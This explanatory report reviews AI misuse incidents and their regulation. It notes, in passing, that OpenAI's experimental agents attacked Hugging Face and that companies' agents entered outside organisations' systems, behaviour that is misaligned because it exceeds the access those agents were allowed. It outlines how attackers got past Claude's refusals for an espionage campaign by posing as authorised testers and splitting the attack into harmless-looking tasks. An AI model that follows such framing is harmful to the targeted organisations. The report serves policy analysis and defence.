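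Independent specialists mostly sided with Anthropic. Dozens signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, although Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had not yet read the paper. *It's not a jailbreak* (Ma, 2026) reported that Moussouris went further than Anthropic and denied that the researchers had jailbroken anything. On the usual definition they had, because Fable 5 refused a plain request and then did much of the same work when they asked differently. Her stronger argument is that finding a flaw, repairing it and testing the repair is everyday defensive work, and that a model unable to help with it would be worse at defence.

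The order was also poorly matched to the problem. Amazon's report concerned what users could get the model to do, but the order restricted access by nationality. If Anthropic had been able to verify users' nationalities, an American criminal could have kept using the technique, while a security team in an allied country would have lost access to the model. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that such unpredictable decisions might lead developers to keep more models private and tell the government less about possible weaknesses.

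### The new classifier and the return

Anthropic spent the next two weeks reviewing the report with the government and Amazon, and trained the additional classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. It says the answers that do get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. It also reports that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" the model. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome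 a "fragile truce".

The new classifier does little to limit what an attacker can obtain, because blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that had found the same flaws in Anthropic's own comparison. It also catches harmless coding and debugging requests more often, and users had already complained that the first version was too restrictive, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes. After Fable 5 returned, Moussouris criticised "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders".

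Anthropic said in June that nobody had shown it a jailbreak of Fable 5 that led to a harmful result. The clearest harm in the episode was that all users, including defenders, lost access to the model for more than two weeks. Afterwards, Anthropic set up a team to monitor jailbreak reports around the clock, opened a public channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, and began working with other companies on a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks.

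### An espionage campaign run through Claude Code

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its programming agent, to try to break into the systems of about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. MITRE, an American non-profit that keeps a public catalogue of cyberattacks, says the group is likely connected to China.

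Claude's training to refuse harmful requests was the first safeguard to fail. The attackers pretended to be security professionals carrying out authorised tests and divided the attack into tasks that each looked legitimate. Glukhov and colleagues had described this kind of task splitting in theory two years earlier.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a flaw, and writing and testing an exploit, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step. In another, it spent two to six hours searching a stolen database for valuable information, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes choosing what to take. The group relied mostly on ordinary open-source security tools, so its main technical achievement was the software that coordinated them.

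At its peak, the operation made thousands of requests, at a rate of several per second, which no human operator could have matched. Anthropic says that the sustained activity triggered detection, but does not say how long the attack had been under way by then. Over the following ten days, the company banned accounts as it identified them, warned affected organisations and shared information with the authorities. Monitoring stopped the campaign only after the group had taken data from some organisations. There was also some evidence that the group had handed its access to other teams, in which case banning the accounts would not have ended every intrusion.

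Claude's speed was useful to the attackers but also made them conspicuous. A more patient group could send fewer requests and spread them over more accounts, though it would lose some of that speed. Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as an important discovery, so the operators had to check its results, which slowed them down.

It is unclear how much Claude added to what the group could already do. Because it was state-sponsored, the group presumably had skilled hackers and could have attacked some of the same organisations without AI. The case is better evidence that AI let a few people attack many targets at once than that it gave them new abilities. Nearly everything publicly known about the campaign comes from Anthropic, which could observe only the group's use of Claude. The company says it responded by expanding its detection of new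 attack patterns, improving its cyber classifiers and prototyping tools to catch autonomous attacks earlier.

### Sexualised images made with Grok

In December 2025, xAI, the developer of Grok, introduced image editing on X, the social network it owns. Anyone could reply to a posted photograph and ask Grok to alter it, and Grok would publish the result in the same conversation. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief by the European non-profit AI Forensics, found that simple, direct requests were enough to produce sexualised pictures of real people, so users did not need a jailbreak.

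Grok's failure to refuse requests made abuse easier, and so did its design on X. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, point out that someone who wanted an abusive image previously had to find a suitable tool, upload a photograph, generate the picture in private and publish it somewhere else. On X, one public reply did all of this, often where the person in the photograph could see it.

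Use of the feature rose sharply after 31 December, when Elon Musk, who controls both X and xAI, shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. In the New York Times investigation *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted 311,762 images of all kinds in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the next nine. They conservatively estimated that at least 41% of the later images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

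The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning research group, put the total at just over three million, partly because it also counted men and children. It found 101 sexualised images of children in a random sample of 20,000 and estimated that Grok had made more than 23,000 such images. With only 101 cases, sampling error alone could move that estimate by about 20% in either direction. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports a separate analysis of one day in early January, which found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour. The New York Times estimate works out at about 8,300 an hour over nine days. The two analyses used different definitions, but their similar results leave little doubt about the scale.

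X introduced restrictions in two stages. On 8 or 9 January, it limited image generation through Grok's public account to paying subscribers. In mid-January, it said it would stop anyone from using the account to edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. DW quotes a narrower part of the announcement, in which X said it would block the generation of images of real people in bikinis or underwear in places where such images are illegal. Neither stage covered Grok's separate app and website, where people could still make sexual images in private.

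### What the restrictions changed

Several groups measured the images before or after the restrictions, but they did not all measure the same thing:

| Dates | Source | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---:|
| 22–30 December | Conger and colleagues | All images posted by Grok | 311,762 |
| 31 December–8 January | Conger and colleagues | All images posted by Grok | More than 4.4 million |
| 25 December–1 January | AI Forensics | Share of images showing people in minimal attire | 53% |
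| 13–14 January | AI Forensics | Share of images showing people in minimal attire | Below 10% |
| 19 February–27 March | Fontana and colleagues | Share of image conversations in which Grok met an explicit request for an intimate image of a real person | About 3% |

The best evidence of improvement is AI Forensics' finding that the sexualised share of images fell from about half to less than a tenth. The share had already fallen by the time X announced the second stage, so X had probably begun to block some requests before saying so. The paywall alone is a less likely explanation. It excluded the unverified users who had made 78% of the images, which would greatly reduce the total, but it would lower the sexualised share only if paying users requested such images much less often than unverified users did.

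The 3% figure does not show a further fall, because Fontana and colleagues counted only cases in which a user explicitly asked for an intimate image and Grok complied, whereas AI Forensics counted any picture of a person in minimal attire. Fontana and colleagues also had no data from before the restrictions, but their study shows that the abuse continued afterwards. A language model flagged 2,643 of about 50,000 image conversations, and a human reviewer confirmed 1,526. In 57 of those, the users presented themselves as the person in the picture, so some of the images may have been consensual.

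For Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), nine reporters sent Grok requests for sexualised pictures, often saying that the subject had not consented. According to the security company Malwarebytes, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts (82%) in the first round and 29 of 43 (67%) in a second round five days later. These rates measure how often Grok complied with abusive requests, while the 3% is the share of all conversations in which Grok made an image that included a successful abusive request. A model can comply with most abusive requests and still have a low share of abusive output if most of its users ask for something else.

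Models from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused the same prompts, which is the clearest evidence that xAI had left out an available protection. Filters for explicit words would have caught only some of the requests, because many asked for a series of small edits to clothing or pose that might look harmless individually. Fontana and colleagues recommend that a safeguard consider together the original photograph, the conversation and the finished image, much as Anthropic's exchange classifier assesses a request and its answer.

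Account bans could also have helped. Nine of the 839 users behind the confirmed cases accounted for about 310 of them (20.3%). Banning those nine would have prevented these cases, provided they did not return under other names.

About 81% of the people whom Fontana and colleagues identified as targets appeared feminine. About 23% seemed to be private individuals, but the model that classified people's public roles was right only about half the time. Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States were among the countries that quickly opened investigations, and Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok on 12 January.

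### Boko Haram and Kriminal.ai

There is much less evidence about terrorist use. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a report that Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, trains members to jailbreak chatbots for help with repairing weapons, designing explosive devices and planning attacks. They add that some former members said they would be willing to use chemical or biological weapons. They do not name a model or connect any attack to a chatbot's answer, so their account does not show which safeguards failed or how much the group gained.

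The group's jailbreak training suggests that refusals hinder it, since it would have little reason to teach people to get past a safeguard that did not stop them. But the training also means that most members do not have to find a jailbreak themselves. Using the model's answers is still difficult, as novices with unrestricted models found in the laboratory trial.

Kriminal.ai reportedly resold access to a jailbroken version of Grok. Customers of such a service do not need to know how the jailbreak works, or even that the underlying model is Grok. The resale points to failures in both the model's refusals and the control of accounts. The service's existence shows that someone expected people to pay for jailbroken access, but not what buyers did with it or whether they could have got the same help for free from an open-weight model.

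### Tumbler Ridge

Before a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, Canada, OpenAI had reportedly banned the attacker's ChatGPT account but had not told the police. If so, the company had found a problem serious enough to act on. The ban ended the attacker's use of that account but could not prevent violence that did not depend on the chatbot.

Hindsight makes it easier to conclude that OpenAI should have reported the account. Companies ban many accounts, nearly 8,000 a day in Anthropic's case, and most have nothing to do with planned violence. Reporting every banned account to the police would make the dangerous cases harder to find and expose many harmless people to investigation. A company needs a threshold for reporting, and people qualified to apply it, before such a case arises. Nobody can know whether a report would have prevented this shooting, since that would also have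 depended on what the police already knew and what they could lawfully do.

### Which failures were jailbreaks

Jailbreaks played a part in four of the six cases, and in two of those the evidence is second-hand:

| Case | Jailbreak | Other weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Yes, a narrow one | None shown |
| Espionage campaign | Yes, of Claude's refusals | Monitoring detected it after some intrusions had succeeded |
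| Grok images | None needed | Safeguards absent at first, then incomplete |
| Boko Haram | Reported | Unknown |
| Kriminal.ai | Reported | A reseller could offer access to others |
| Tumbler Ridge | Not the reported failure | No report to the police after the ban |

Better resistance to jailbreaks would not have prevented the Grok images, which caused the most widely documented harm of the six incidents. xAI first needed to make its model refuse plain requests, as its competitors' models did. In the espionage campaign, stronger refusals might have delayed the attackers, but faster detection of misuse across many requests would probably have protected more of the victims.

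Official responses were not proportionate to the harm. The US government forced Fable 5 off the market within about a day of Amazon's call, over a jailbreak whose results weaker models could match. Grok remained available in most countries after producing millions of sexualised images. After X announced new restrictions, Grok still complied with most of the abusive requests that Reuters sent.

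## Laws, release rules and reporting channels

Where the main European and US rules on AI misuse cover safeguards at all, they mostly leave the developer to choose a standard and then justify, publish or follow it. None of them sets a minimum number of hours that a safeguard must withstand attacks by experts, or a minimum share of harmful requests that a model must refuse.

| Rule | Testing | Required robustness | Publication | Enforcement |
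|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Required, including attempted jailbreaks | "Sufficiently robust", with no figure | Full report to the regulator, public summary where necessary | EU AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | As the developer's own framework provides | None | Safety framework, with redactions | State Attorney General |
| US executive order of June 2026 | Voluntary, for hacking ability | None | None | None |
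| US TAKE IT DOWN Act | None | None | None | Prosecutors and the Federal Trade Commission |

### Europe's Code of Practice

The AI Act requires companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose models in Europe to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. It presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Code of Practice offers a more detailed way to comply, but it is voluntary, and companies that don't sign it must still obey the Act. Its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching* reports that Meta declined to sign, complaining that the Code went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act".

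Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code, a company decides in advance how much risk it will accept from a model, tests the model and its safeguards, and normally sends the EU's AI Office a full report by the time the model goes on the market. The safeguards must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)". The Code does not define "sufficiently" numerically, and the company has to justify its own risk limit and leave a margin in case attackers get past its safeguards.

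The reference to fine-tuning makes this test hard for open-weight models to pass. Attackers have undone even the most durable safeguards in public weights at little cost, so a company releasing a very capable model would probably have to argue that the model is acceptable without safeguards. The Code's suggestions include keeping the weights private at first and widening access gradually.

The Code normally requires outside evaluators to take part in the testing, and it treats 20 business days as long enough for most evaluations. A company can go without outside evaluators if it has searched and found nobody qualified, or if the model is no riskier than one it has already assessed.

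The company still has wide discretion over the tests. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) point out that the Act requires adversarial testing but does not specify which evaluations provide meaningful evidence. Their own results depended heavily on how they scored the answers. They gave 18 models several versions of each test item and scored the answers for safety. The scores were 14 to 37 points lower, out of 100, when they counted only the worst answer to each item instead of the average.

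The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test a model itself, require better safeguards or have a model withdrawn. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Office prefers to start with technical discussions, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

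The EU AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, says the Office asked both companies about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. The requests concerned incidents in which the companies' own AI agents had got into outside organisations' systems. Legal experts disagree about whether the EU AI Act applies. The Office has therefore yet to show how it would treat a safeguard that failed against a malicious user.

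### California's SB 53

California law requires large developers of frontier models to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework (Counsel Stack, 2025). Among other things, the framework must describe how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The company chooses the thresholds. It may redact passages to protect trade secrets or security, but must describe and justify each redaction (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*).

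A developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. This makes voluntary promises legally enforceable, but it also gives lawyers a reason to keep them vague. It is much harder to prove that a company broke a promise to take "appropriate" action than a promise to stop every known universal jailbreak within a week.

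Legislators weakened California's SB 53 before passing it. The California State Assembly lists amendments that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. A jailbreak that a researcher finds before any attacker uses it may not count as a reportable incident. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so outsiders cannot use them to count failures.

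Older laws may prove just as important. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026, the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cited the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws on its first page. The case is unlikely to settle what a developer owes the public when a customer misuses a model, because it concerns the July attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's own experimental agents carried out.

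### The American early-access framework

President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June 2026. It sets up a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners". Those partners may get a model before the public does. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of hacking ability. The order sets no standard for the safeguards around a model.

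An earlier draft gave the government 90 days. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, calls the change a minor win for the technology industry, which still feared that the voluntary system would become compulsory. The order expressly bars using its framework to create a licensing requirement. Ten days later, the government used export controls to force Fable 5 off the market, so a developer could still lose its right to sell a model even without a licensing law.

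The order is firmer about attackers. It tells the Attorney General to give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

### Laws on sexual images

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which the United States passed in 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, online platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim. The law applies after publication and does not require image models to block any requests. At the rate The New York Times estimated for Grok in January, about 400,000 sexualised images could appear in 48 hours.

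Europe's Code is little more help with non-consensual intimate images. It mentions them as an example of a risk that companies should consider, but not among the four that every signatory must assess: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model. It also defines a systemic risk as one specific to the most advanced capabilities. Much weaker models can make a fake nude from a person's photograph, so a company could plausibly argue that this part of the Code does not apply.

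### What developers promise

Many developers had published safety frameworks before any law required them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the frameworks of 12 companies as they stood in December 2025. All 12 included measures against misuse of a released model, and nine set conditions for halting a release. Only seven committed to drawing out a model's full abilities during testing. A company that does not do this may underestimate how strong its safeguards need to be.

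The promises differ greatly in how much they would demand:

- Anthropic's policy at the time required red teaming to show that attackers with realistic access were "highly unlikely" to consistently obtain help that greatly increased their ability to cause a catastrophe. It also required the company to find and fix jailbreaks promptly.
- OpenAI undertook to choose a way of measuring each safeguard and a level of effectiveness for it to reach.
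- Google DeepMind required a written argument that the remaining risk was acceptable, which its own governance body would review before release.
- G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, set a top level at which safeguards should resist jailbreak attempts backed by a state.
- xAI described thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize".

G42's top level looks unattainable at present, since AISI's experts have found a universal jailbreak in every system they have tested. Anthropic's standard is easier to defend because it refers to realistic access, and AISI's testers often have far more. But an outsider who doesn't know what counts as "consistently" would struggle to prove that Anthropic had broken the standard.

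There is little evidence on whether companies keep these promises. METR compares the wording of policies. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares companies' public documents with a draft of the Code. Neither checks what the companies did. Individual gaps sometimes become public, such as the 11 months in which Anthropic ran contractors' conversations without its bioweapon filters, but they cannot show how often companies comply. In summer 2026, the Future of Life Institute's graders came closer to judging conduct. They gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment, Meta a D+ and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) a D−.

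### A severity scale for jailbreaks

A rule that requires developers to fix or report serious jailbreaks needs a definition of "serious". After the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It rates a jailbreak on four criteria:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. Output that an expert must sort through to find the few useful results scores lower.
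- Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill with language models someone needs to turn the known technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public jailbreak gets the full score, while one that took specialists months to find, or that a trusted researcher has kept secret, gets 0.

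The assessor adds up the scores and converts the total into a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak with no capability gain is level 0, however broad or well known it is. For any other jailbreak, the total sets a minimum level, which assessors may raise if, for example, a narrow jailbreak has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software or no quick fix exists.

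In Anthropic's Log4Shell example, the jailbreak would have been above level 0 in December 2021 but would be at level 0 today, even though the model's output is the same. Measuring against current tools makes sense for deciding what to fix first but is less suitable for tracking progress. As open-weight models improve, the same jailbreaks will receive lower severity ratings even if no developer strengthens a safeguard, so a fall in average severity could simply mean that attackers have better alternatives. Publishing a secret jailbreak also affects its rating by raising its discoverability from 0 to the maximum.

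An assessor can strongly influence a jailbreak's rating by choosing the baseline. Anthropic says weaker models could match everything in Amazon's report on Fable 5. If so, the jailbreak that took the model off the market would probably rate level 0 on the scale Anthropic drafted afterwards. That rating may be right, but governments have reason to want someone other than Anthropic to assign it.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) makes this objection based on experience in software security. Its author argues that a scale owned by the companies it grades will lack credibility, and would prefer an owner such as OWASP, a non-profit security organisation that is developing its own scoring system for AI flaws. The author is a founding member of that project. The article also criticises the scale for ignoring where a model is used. A jailbreak of a customer-service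 chatbot is much less dangerous than the same jailbreak of an agent that controls a company's servers.

### How to report a jailbreak

Only OpenAI and Anthropic offer researchers a definite way to report jailbreaks, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. To report a jailbreak related to weapons of mass destruction, a researcher must apply to the company's bounty programme, be accepted and sign a confidentiality agreement. The company then grades the submission against criteria the researcher cannot see. Anthropic's terms forbid participants from disclosing even resolved jailbreaks "without express consent", and OpenAI's confidentiality terms cover all prompts, answers and findings.

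These agreements can outlast any danger from the jailbreak. They also make it unclear whether a researcher may warn a second company whose model has the same weakness. The alternative is to post the jailbreak on social media, where attackers can use it before anyone has fixed the weakness.

Anthropic's newer channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is much more open. Anyone can use it without signing a confidentiality agreement. They can also tell other affected companies, and can publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the greater openness to outside pressure after the model was withdrawn, since a jailbreak for biological weapons could be at least as dangerous.

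Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google directs people to the feedback buttons in its products, which let them flag a bad answer but not explain the method that produced it. SpaceXAI provides an email address, which Barton-Cooper used in October 2025 to report a universal jailbreak. The report included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, but Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply.

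Europe's Code gives some testers better terms. Signatories promise not to retaliate against independent evaluators who follow certain rules, and cannot normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days. They may delay it longer in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk. But companies set the criteria for choosing these evaluators. The Code lists bug bounties separately and does not specify whether participants get the same protection.

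### The case for secrecy and an independent clearing house

Developers have a good reason to keep an unfixed jailbreak secret, since attackers could use it at once. Google also justifies not running a disclosure programme by saying that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Anthropic's new classifier took about two weeks, which supports their view for narrow jailbreaks, but the redesign of its Constitutional Classifiers suggests that Google has a point about deeper weaknesses.

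Companies may also be tempted to leave reports unanswered to avoid legal liability. Legal scholars have warned that a record of known risks could help people who later sue a developer for negligence.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish their grading criteria, accept reports all year and limit confidentiality to harmful answers and full prompts. Researchers could then describe a jailbreak in general terms once the company had fixed it or a set period had passed. In the longer run, they propose an independent clearing house, which would handle a report in four steps:

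1. It would check the researcher's identity and receive the jailbreak securely.
2. It would grade the jailbreak by a common standard, with specialists to judge whether the answers were dangerous.
3. It would tell all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and give the developers a limited period to fix the problem.
4. It would then help the researcher publish, pay a reward from a fund supplied by the developers, and release statistics on how often jailbreaks occur and how long each company takes to fix them.

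This approach follows the CERT Coordination Center, which has handled reports of software flaws in the same way since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into the same process, though developers can choose whether to engage. The June executive order also creates a "clearinghouse", but that one coordinates the search for flaws in ordinary software and the distribution of patches.

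A software patch usually closes a particular hole for good, whereas AISI expected to find new jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 similar to those OpenAI had blocked. Even a general description of a fixed jailbreak could therefore help someone find the next one. A clearing house would also hold a collection of working attacks on every major model, which foreign intelligence services would badly want to steal. These risks are reasons for strict security and cautious publication, but they don't justify letting each developer decide alone whether to tell its competitors and the government about a dangerous technique.

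### Whether rules have reduced misuse

There seems to be no before-and-after study showing that any of these rules reduced misuse. Most of the rules are too recent for such a study. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the AI Office could not impose fines until August.

Some safeguards improved before regulators could enforce either SB 53 or the Code, although companies may have been preparing for both. The time AISI's experts needed to jailbreak a model for biological misuse had already risen fortyfold. Signing the Code also does not guarantee strong protection. Emmerson and colleagues gave Mistral AI, a signatory, 17.9 out of 100 for safety across the Code's four main risks, the lowest score among nine developers. Meta, which refused to sign, got 33.9. These scores do not measure legal compliance, and two companies are too few to judge the Code by.

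Grok's share of sexualised images fell sharply in January 2026, which is the nearest thing to a before-and-after comparison. Official pressure may well have contributed, but X faced public anger and bad publicity at the same time.
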